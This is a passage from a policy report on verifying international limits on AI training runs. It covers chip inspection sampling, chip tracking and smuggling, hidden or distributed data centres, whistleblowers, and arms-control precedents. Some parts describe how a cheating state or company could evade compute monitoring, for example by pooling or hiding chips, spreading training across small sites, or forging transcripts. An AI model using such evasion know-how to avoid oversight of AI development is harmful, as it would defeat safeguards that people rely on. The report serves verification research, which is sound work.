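Shavit doubts that the gap matters much. Research on scaling suggests that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows, so a run that uses less than twice the compute limit may give a cheater little advantage. This argument is plausible when the limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it would be less reassuring if the limit sat just below the point at which a dangerous skill appears.

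### The sum for recent chips and models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To finish a run that size in thirty days, a prover would need 193,000 H100s running at full speed. Colossus 1 alone had the computing power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the run were hidden among 10 million similar chips, the verifier would need about 125 inspections every thirty days, or about 1,500 a year, for a 90% chance of finding it.

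The assumption of full speed favours the prover. If the chips reached only 40% of their maximum speed, the run would need two and a half times as many of them, and 50 inspections would be enough.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to enforce a much lower threshold. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere on earth would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. Assuming each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or four or five per working day, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The staffing estimate leaves out the computing needed to check the transcripts behind the snapshots.

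Shavit's estimate assumed a stock of chips more than five times as large as the real one in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by mid-2025. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year, and the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives that year as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the mid-2025 stock by this growth gives about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, almost exactly the computing power in Shavit's scenario.

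| Run to catch anywhere in the world | Inspections every 30 days | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 19,500 | 237,000 | 237 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 390 | 4,700 | 5 |

The stock figure is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the total were off by that much, the lower threshold would require between about 160 and 360 inspectors. The count includes chips not yet installed and leaves out chips from smaller manufacturers.

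The prover could put its secret run on the fastest chips and so use fewer of them, which makes the run harder to find if the verifier picks all chips with equal probability. The verifier can remove this advantage by picking chips in proportion to their speed. Epoch AI cites a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. If a Blackwell chip were two and a half times as fast as a Hopper chip, a verifier sampling from all 7 million with equal probability would need about 50% more inspections to find a run on Blackwell chips alone than one who weighted the sample by speed.

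If the threshold stays fixed, the workload grows as fast as the world's computing power. At 2.6 times a year, the number of inspectors needed would rise from 237 in 2026 to about 1,600 in 2028. The growth shows no sign of stopping. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the threshold rose at that pace, the number of inspections would fall by almost half each year.

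### Stretching a run or spreading it out

A prover gains little chance of escaping detection by training on fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to land on one of those chips, but the verifier gets more rounds of inspection. Suppose a run would take up 20% of the prover's chips for 30 days, and the verifier samples enough chips for a 90% chance of detection. Stretching the run over 300 days lowers that chance only to about 88%. Across the cases Shavit calculated, with runs up to a hundred times longer, the reduction stays below 5%.

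The prover could instead use many chips for a short time, hoping that most of them take no snapshot. Shavit proves that this makes detection more likely. The Chinchilla run takes 6,670 chip-days, so it produces about 667 snapshots on average, however the prover arranges it. On 222 chips over thirty days, many chips hold several snapshots, and about 211 hold at least one. On 2,220 chips over three days, only 26% of the chips hold a snapshot, but that gives an inspector about 576 chips to find.

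Taking snapshots too rarely increases the number of inspections needed. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP spread among 10 million chips, taking one snapshot per chip every hundred days instead of every ten would raise the number of inspections from 125 to 460. Taking one every five days would save only six inspections compared with every ten, because 95% of the chips already hold a snapshot at the ten-day rate. The verifier therefore has little reason to interrupt the prover's work more often than every ten days.

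All these figures assume that an inspector who finds the right chip always detects the violation, either because the snapshot reveals the run or because the inspector notices tampering. If inspectors could recognise only one forged transcript in ten, they would need about 1,250 inspections instead of 125. Nobody has measured that rate for transcripts forged by a well-funded prover, so it is a much larger source of uncertainty than the number of chips in the world.

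### Provers that pool their chips

Several provers can make a run harder to find by sharing it, so that each uses a smaller fraction of its chips. If one company with a million H100s carried out the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP alone, it would use 19% of its chips, and 12 inspections there would have a 90% chance of finding the run. If ten such companies split the run equally, each would use 1.9% of its chips, and 12 inspections at one of them would have only a 20% chance.

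Shavit proposes treating all provers as one and sampling from their combined stock. The ten companies together have 10 million chips, so the verifier needs 125 inspections in total, or about 12 at each company. Pooling chips helps the companies evade a verifier who audits one company at a time, but not one who can inspect them all.

Renting has the same effect as pooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, but owned very few of these chips and rented the rest from cloud companies. A regulator who knew which chips OpenAI was using could check them for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 21 inspections every thirty days. A regulator who inspected each owner separately would see only the share of those chips that the owner rented out.

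Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so the cooperation of five companies would bring most of it into the sample. The other 29% was still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, thirty times what the run would need. National borders are a harder obstacle than the number of owners. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and neither government can send inspectors into the other's data centres without an agreement.

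The verifier can sample only the chips on its list. If the prover did half of the run on unlisted chips, the 125 inspections would have a 68% chance of detecting the run, instead of 90%. If it did the whole run on unlisted chips, the chance would be zero, however many inspections the verifier made.

### False alarms

A test that is almost always right still produces many false alarms when the verifier runs it millions of times. If the verifier screens 2 million workloads a day and the test flags one in 10,000 innocent workloads, an honest prover will set off about 200 alerts a day, or 73,000 a year.

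If the prover cheats in one workload out of 100,000, the daily sample contains about 20 illicit workloads, and a test that detects 90% of them flags 18. The verifier then sees 218 alerts instead of 200, and only 8% of them are genuine. The verifier can't tell from the daily total that anything has changed, because the number of false alarms varies by about 14 from day to day by chance.

Over a hundred days, the cheating adds 1,800 alerts to an expected 20,000, far more than chance would explain. But the verifier can detect the excess only if it knows the normal error rate very accurately. Otherwise, the prover could claim that its chips had become 9% more error-prone, which would produce the same total.

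Cankaya names two innocent causes of a mismatch: a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, and inspection software that misjudges an unusual case. Repeating the test on another machine would clear up most bit-flip errors, but not the misjudgments, because the same software would repeat the mistake. For those, the verifier would need a different test or a person to look at the case. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every such fault as a deliberate violation.

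Another reason not to inspect more chips than is needed to detect the violation is that smaller samples produce fewer false alarms. If one chip inspection in 1,000 wrongly suggested tampering, the 237,000 inspections a year for runs of 10^25 FLOP would produce 237 false alarms. The 4,700 inspections for runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce about five, few enough to investigate each one properly.

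The verifier can also require more than one failure before it raises an alarm. In the first example, the verifier samples 300 records and 1% of all records are illicit. If the test also wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, raising an alarm after a single failure would catch the cheat 95% of the time but accuse an honest prover 26% of the time. Waiting for two failures cuts the false accusation rate to less than 4%, but lowers the chance of catching the cheat to 80%. Raising the sample to 473 records brings that chance back to 95%, with a false accusation rate of about 8%.

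## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A verifier could inspect every chip on its list and still miss a training run on 100,000 unlisted H100s in a disused mine, so it needs separate evidence that no large group of chips is missing from the list.

A verifier can look for undeclared chips or for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends doing both but relying mainly on the chips. Few factories can make them, so inspectors can start counting at a small number of sites. Buildings are easier to hide, and the party being checked may not need a large one if it can train a model across many small sites.

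### Following chips from the factory

Shavit notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make circuits fine enough for efficient AI training. No single verifier could watch them all, so a group of governments would do it together and track each chip from there:

1. Inspectors monitor the production lines, for instance with continuous video of the key machines, and count the wafers (discs of silicon that each hold many chips).
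2. The wafers go to other plants, which cut them up and package the chips. Many more companies do this work, so each one has to record what it receives and passes on. If a batch disappears, the last holder is responsible.
3. When a chip reaches its final owner, its unique serial number goes into a directory under that owner's name.
4. Owners report every resale and every damaged chip. If one owner reports large losses, the governments investigate.
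5. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

The count at the factory has to include rejects. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each. If it reports that 60% of the chips work when the true figure is 70%, it can keep 60,000 working chips undeclared.

The random checks in step 5 catch owners who secretly pass chips on. As with sampled records, about 300 checks would very probably expose an owner who had passed on 1% of its chips. Inspectors need to read the number on each chip they check, not just count servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026). According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits.

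Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips until they are destroyed, but suggest exempting people who own only a few. A prover could abuse the exemption by buying through front companies, since a thousand of them with 50 chips each would hold 50,000 chips.

### Old chips and smuggled chips

A directory opened today would have to start with the chips already sold, equivalent to roughly 31 million H100s by the estimate in the previous section. If governments traced 99% of that total, the equivalent of 310,000 H100s would still be missing. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still work out who owns many older chips and where they are, but the total is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips was about a million H100-equivalents too high because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. If a verifier made the same mistake,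 honest owners would appear to be hiding chips.

Smuggling is the best available evidence of how chips escape a control system. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power.

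Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gives about 530,000. It depends heavily on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by what each one probably sells, and gives about 700,000. It borrows its method from CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Because of this shared method, the broad agreement between the two organisations is weaker support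 than agreement between independent estimates would be.

In one of Epoch AI's cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. A directory would make similar checks routine, and would have let inspectors ask for those chips by serial number.

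These figures are an imperfect guide to how many chips would escape under an agreement. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers now only have to deceive the exporting side, whereas under an agreement China would have promised to help trace the chips. But a state that broke its promise could organise smuggling on a larger scale than private dealers, who often sell a few hundred chips at a time.

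### Chips that report where they are

Scher and Thiergart discuss a way to locate chips without visiting them. Servers in known places send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The time between sending the message and receiving the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Delaying the replies can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer, because the signal can't be made to travel faster.

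The weak point is that an attacker who extracts the key can have another device answer from the permitted place while the chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this method. The method also requires new chips or an extra processor attached to existing ones.

Baker and colleagues describe a stricter variant, in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence. Chips in a hidden data centre would soon become useless, so the verifier would not have to find them. But this would give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down legitimate work, and it depends on the same unproven protection against tampering.

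### New factories and gaming cards

A state that makes its own chips can keep them out of the directory from the start. In Shavit's design, other countries would notice a new chip factory by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. They would lose that warning if the state learned to build the machines itself.

China is the country most likely to develop a separate supply. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, cannot catch up with Nvidia. But a hidden project would only need enough chips for one forbidden run. Outsiders also disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, with estimates for 2025 by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differing by 50%. If one estimate of a country's yearly output were 400,000 H100-equivalents and another 600,000, the verifier could not tell whether 200,000 were missing.

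The directory would still not cover gaming cards. They connect to each other more slowly than data-centre chips do, which makes large training runs inefficient, but people can buy them without attracting attention.

The table shows a possible hidden cluster for each gap. Only the smuggling figure is estimated from evidence, and the others are examples. The times assume that one project controls all the chips and runs them at full speed, so real runs would take longer.

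| Gap | Example | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold before the directory | 1% of the world's stock untraced | 310,000 | 4 |
| Smuggling | Epoch AI's central estimate for China | 660,000 | 2 |
| New domestic factories | One year's disputed output | 200,000 | 6 |
| Gaming cards | 30,000 cards | 10,000 | 116 |
| Many small sites | 20 unreported sites with 5,000 chips each | 100,000 | 12 |

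### Training spread over many sites

The last row of the table describes a case in which no single site looks large. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few big data centres as long as such runs are legal, but expect cheats to spread them out. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for the worst case, in which training across distant sites is almost as efficient as training in one place. Inspectors would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

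Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the outside connections of small sites that the verifier knows about. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging adjustments to its weights, while chips that answer prompts only need to receive and send text. A group of 128 chips could therefore have fast internal connections and a slow connection to everything else.

By Cankaya's traffic figures, 128 chips answering prompts would need about 48 megabytes a second of bandwidth. One set of adjustments to a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes, so sending it once at that speed would take 4.6 hours. A training run of 100,000 steps, with one exchange per step, would take more than fifty years.

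The prover can reduce this obstacle by exchanging less data. If the sites exchanged adjustments only every 500 steps and compressed them to a quarter of their size, the exchanges would take about ten days in total. The model might turn out worse, but a cheating prover may accept that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) names progress in distributed training as one reason indirect checks like this are hard to make secure. The limit also doesn't affect sites that the verifier has not found.

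### What outsiders can see

A large cluster uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, or about 150 megawatts with servers and network equipment included. Satellites may be able to photograph the power lines and cooling equipment needed for this load, and infrared images may show the heat. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking company accounts and suppliers' records for spending on this scale.

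The evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 5,000 chips need only 7.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. That is an average of about 3,200 chips, or roughly 5 megawatts, per site.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Seawater would cool them well, and existing undersea cables carry far more power than the chips would need. Repairs would be the hard part. Large clusters break down every few hours, and technicians often fix them by unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. Microsoft's best-known underwater test used one capsule that drew 240 kilowatts. A 150-megawatt cluster would need the equivalent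 of 625 of them, plus many spare parts to compensate for the lack of repairs.

Once the capsules were running, outsiders would probably not detect their heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Listening for them might work slightly better, but it would be hard to tell whose noise it was. They would be easiest to find during construction and maintenance. Building them takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide its chips underground or in a building disguised as another kind of industrial site. Nobody has tested this engineering assessment by trying to find a hidden cluster.

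According to Harack, Trager and colleagues, outside observation can show in broad terms what a state invests in chips and power, but gives no reliable detail about its computations. If an agreement requires states to declare every large cluster, however, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it computes. The verifier then only has to establish that an undeclared building contains AI chips, and can ask to inspect it.

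Baker and colleagues suggest looking for chips hidden inside a declared data centre the way nuclear inspectors look for concealed rooms, by comparing the building with its plans, including during construction.

### People who know about the violation

The officials who ordered a hidden data centre and the engineers who use it may know about it, and so may its builders, guards, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

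A violation is harder to keep secret when more people take part in it. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. If careful vetting reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report from a group of 287 would fall to 25%. These percentages are illustrative, and people's decisions aren't independent, because one threat can silence a whole team.

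Baker and colleagues propose three ways to learn what such people know. The first is a protected whistleblower programme, which the United Nations (2025) also lists among four ways to verify claims about advanced AI. Employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Each employee would read what the employer had declared about that employee's work, on a screen that neither the employer's representative nor the verifier's could see. Someone who knows nothing of a secret project may still notice a false declaration, such as the wrong number of chips for their team.

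Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps it collect. It reported about $600 million in awards for 2023. To discourage false accusations, the verifier could pay only when other evidence confirms a report.

Interviews can also catch people who are hiding something. Inspectors ask several employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. Employees who have agreed on a story in advance may struggle to keep it consistent when asked about details. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff about their work. That would make secret work at those sites riskier, but would reveal less about sites the inspectors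 do not know about.

The third way is national intelligence, which includes recruiting spies, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. It does not need the prover's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe it.

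### When the state punishes disclosure

People are less likely to speak up if the state imprisons whistleblowers or threatens their families. The state may also watch employees through cameras or compromised computers, so an anonymous website would not protect them. The compulsory visits described above are meant to solve this problem, because an employee who goes with everyone else does not stand out. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum.

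The state could respond by sending only loyal employees, or impostors. The verifier could check names against published research and test whether visitors know what their jobs require. The state could also limit the project to a few vetted people and tell each as little as possible. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the programme might not overcome a determined effort of this kind. Intelligence agencies may do better because they don't depend on volunteers, but a small, isolated team is a harder target for them too.

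All three methods could start soon because they need little new technology. However, nobody knows how often they would detect a hidden AI project. Known cases can't settle the question, because they leave out every project that stayed secret. The methods may also become less effective as AI systems take over engineering work, since a secret project would then need fewer people.

### Whether monitoring encourages secret production

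Monitoring the known factories could give a state a reason to build a secret one. If every chip from the known factories were listed in a directory and subject to possible inspection, an unregistered chip would be worth more to a state that wanted to cheat. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in chip smuggling in 2025 to changes in US export controls that made smuggling more rewarding, which gives this objection some support.

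One reply is that export controls deny a country chips, whereas an agreement could allow legal sales to resume, so a state that mainly wanted more computing power would have less reason to make chips in secret. In July 2025, the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, and demand on the grey market appeared to fall. Epoch AI adds that it is unclear whether demand recovered when legal sales failed to resume. This reply does not apply to a state that wants chips that nobody can inspect.

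For that state, the main obstacle is hiding a factory, which would need lithography machines and a large skilled workforce. Even a change to an existing chip would be hard to conceal. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about it, because every change needs several approvals.

These obstacles would shrink if a state openly built a chip industry with its own machines and trained staff. It could then underreport the output of a declared factory, which would be much easier than hiding a whole factory. Inspectors would need access to such factories from the day they opened, because they could not reliably work out later how many chips had already left.

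## Use in agreements between states

Inspectors can monitor a foreign chip factory only if its government lets them in. A regulator can fine a company that refuses inspection, but no court can force a rival state to open a data centre. States get this access by agreement, usually by offering the same access in return.

Each state in such an agreement is both a prover and a verifier. If American negotiators want to read the prompts that Chinese data centres process, they must expect Chinese inspectors to ask for American prompts. Both sides therefore have a reason to choose checks that they would accept themselves.

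The prover is harder to identify in agreements between states than in domestic oversight. A government may want a forbidden model as much as the company that trains it, and may help the company hide it. A verifier is therefore safest treating a government and its companies as one prover and holding the government responsible for what its companies do.

Equal treatment is hard to define when the two states have such different numbers of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 3 million in China. By Shavit's formula, Chinese inspectors would have to examine about 280 chips in the United States every thirty days for a 90% chance of finding a secret run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while American inspectors would have to examine only 38 in China. If each state let the other examine 38 chips, China's chance of finding such a run would be 27%. China could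 reasonably call that unfair, but the United States could reasonably object to having seven times as many chips examined as China.

### One agreement, from declaration to response

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set number of FLOP on the chips that the agreement covers. A run of that size is allowed only if the state has declared it and the other side can monitor it. Both states keep their models, but each gives up the chance to surprise the other in return for early warning.

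With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the agreement might work like this:

1. Each state passes a law that makes its AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep records they cannot alter unnoticed.
2. An American company plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Before it starts, the US government declares the cluster, the dates and the expected FLOP, and hands over hashes of the code and data.
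3. A technical secretariat, which both states govern, receives a narrow set of records on chip use. It compares them with the lists of chips and with other evidence.
4. If something does not fit, the secretariat asks for managed access, a visit during which the host may cover up whatever has no bearing on the question.
5. If the visit confirms a breach, the states respond in the way they agreed on beforehand.

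Declared runs are easier to check than undeclared ones. For example, a Chinese data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents, declared as answering customers' prompts, might draw full power around the clock but send out almost no text. At full speed, its chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. If the agreement allows two weeks for questions and a visit, inspectors would arrive before the run was over. But a site with 200,000 chips could finish in less than six days. Two weeks is soon enough only for sites with up to about 83,000 chips running at full speed, or about 200,000 running at 40% of their maximum speed.

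Larger sites need monitoring while they operate. Daley wants chips that report during training and a fast procedure for challenging a state, because discovering a violation after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

Daley notes that a real system would also depend on the other countries that host chips and cloud services. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. If a Chinese company trained a large model in one of these data centres, the parties would have to know which government must declare the training run and who may inspect the building.

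### What arms control has shown

Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people in AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. It tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for others to react. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, and for unused material that could go straight into a weapon, the deadline for detection is about a month. An agreement on training runs also needs to specify the smallest run the verifier must detect and how quickly the verifier must detect it.

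In arms control, states check each other under a procedure they have negotiated. The procedure can be very intrusive, as it was under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, or entirely remote, like the worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear tests.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, combined data exchanges with up to eighteen inspections a year. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* recalls that many people had doubted such checks could be credible, and that they took decades of negotiation to develop. Inspectors compared the declared data with samples, much as the designs for AI would, and neither side ever opened its whole arsenal. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, because relations between the two governments had broken down, above all over Ukraine, and not because inspectors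 could no longer count missiles. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The test-ban talks of 1963 show that a negotiation can fail over how much doubt to accept. Instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The parties also disagreed about procedures, and instead of a comprehensive ban they signed a treaty later that year that did not cover underground tests.

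Daley calls both numbers political judgements, and a hypothetical example shows how little they had to do with science. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Inspectors would have better odds if they chose the most suspicious tremors. But neither government could calculate whether 14% was enough to deter the other or whether 31% was worth the extra risk of spying. Negotiators over AI would have to make the same kind of judgement about how many chips to inspect.

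### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors under the INF treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. They did this by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). The article argues that AI has no comparable signal, because no outside measurement of a model's weights can show whether the model would start a conflict or disobey an order to stop.

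That objection is strong against rules about what a model will do, but weaker against Daley's case, since a large training run needs chips, power and cooling that outsiders can partly see. But the same machines also do permitted work. Daley places AI clusters between two examples that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare, a missile silo and a fermenter. A cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, which is large and stays where it is, but a silo has only one purpose. The use of a cluster is as ambiguous as that of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and stands in a factory full of commercial secrets.

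Panda also wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche on the limits of the nuclear comparison. According to Minval Politika's summary, they point out that nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI, and that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies build most AI and move faster than regulators. They also think admirers of nuclear governance credit it with successes that experts still dispute.

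The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, regards AI as a general-purpose technology and the contest over it as industrial competition for computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, for which arms control was never designed. This is a good argument against treating models like warheads, which can be counted and capped. Monitoring computing power and chip factories, as verifiers propose, may still be possible, but it would expose states' industrial strength, which they have more reason to guard than the number of missiles they have.

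A deeper difference from nuclear arms control is whether the parties believe they can win. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's retaliation. Daley uses methods from arms control without that assumption, because a state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly lacks that reason for restraint.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

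Daley's central argument is that easing one verification problem can make another worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves the other side less sure that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Better software for analysing the data can find violations in less evidence, but it can also extract more from evidence that looks harmless. In Daley's examples, a series of totals reveals how often a company runs experiments, and records of breakdowns reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, such records might show when the next model will arrive. A state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored data years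 later, with software that does not exist yet.

Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs considerably weaken this argument. The network tap described in June 2026 gives the verifier only hashes, which smarter software could not reverse as long as the data were hard to guess. Better analysis would then help the verifier with the evidence it is allowed to see without exposing the rest.

Even where the parties share plain numbers, they can share less detail. If twenty data centres each report their monthly FLOP to three significant figures, each report carries about 10 bits, and the rival can follow every expansion and breakdown. The whole country would reveal at most 20 bits a month if each centre reported only whether it stayed below the threshold, and less in practice because most of the answers would be predictable.

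These designs do not remove all leaks. Inspectors still learn where the chips are and how many exist, and they see other things during visits. A government also cannot control what the other side adds to this information through spying. Daley wants the parties to separate the evidence of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. Daley calls this filterability and says that nobody knows whether it can work for AI computing against a hostile state. Research has so far measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks.

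Cryptography cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. During the test-ban debates, critics pointed out that a nuclear explosion in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground less. The effect was real, but using it to hide a test depended on the rock, the digging and the containment of the blast. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise assume the worst about a possible flaw in a network tap. For similar reasons, Panda and McKeon advise against building verification around worst cases.

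Daley's argument fits inspections, interviews and physical sensors well, but hashes and proofs less well. For now, it applies to most of what a negotiator could offer, because inspectors and interviewers could start work immediately, while nobody has built the tap for rival states or produced a proof of a complete training run.

As a partial remedy, Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on which attacks to test for, and have independent teams attack the equipment and repeat each other's work. A panel trusted by both states would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods of attack secret. A critic who claimed that the system was easy to fool would have to dispute a measured result. The tests will not resolve such disputes if the states do not trust the panel.

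### When a leading state would agree

Daley thinks mutual warning makes sense for both states if they expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a panicked effort to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A leader that expects a decisive and lasting advantage would refuse, because warning gives its rival time to respond.

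Suppose that a leading state values a lasting monopoly on the best AI at 200 units, and that an agreement on mutual warning would halve its chance of getting one but save it 20 units in crash programmes and false alarms. If the state thinks it has a 10% chance of a monopoly, it loses 10 units from the lower chance and should sign. At 40%, the loss is 40 units and it should refuse. The break-even point is 20%. The state that is behind gains from both the leader's lower chance of a monopoly and its own savings, so its enthusiasm makes the leader suspicious.

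Much therefore depends on beliefs about the future that nobody can verify, and a breakthrough could change them suddenly. A state that signed when it put its chances at 10% might want to leave a year later.

Washington currently leans against international AI agreements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which his administration calls super intelligence, or SI. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China benefits whenever everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees an obstacle on both sides because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

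A state that leads in AI cannot be certain that its lead will last or that it knows about everything its rival is doing. With monitoring, it would know whether the rival was about to overtake it. Both states also lose if an AI system causes a war that neither wanted. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026.

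These arguments support an agreement on warning much better than one on limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while keeping today's safe uses of AI available. A leading state that signed would give up the models that keep it ahead, so it would sign only if it thought those models were dangerous to itself, whoever built them.

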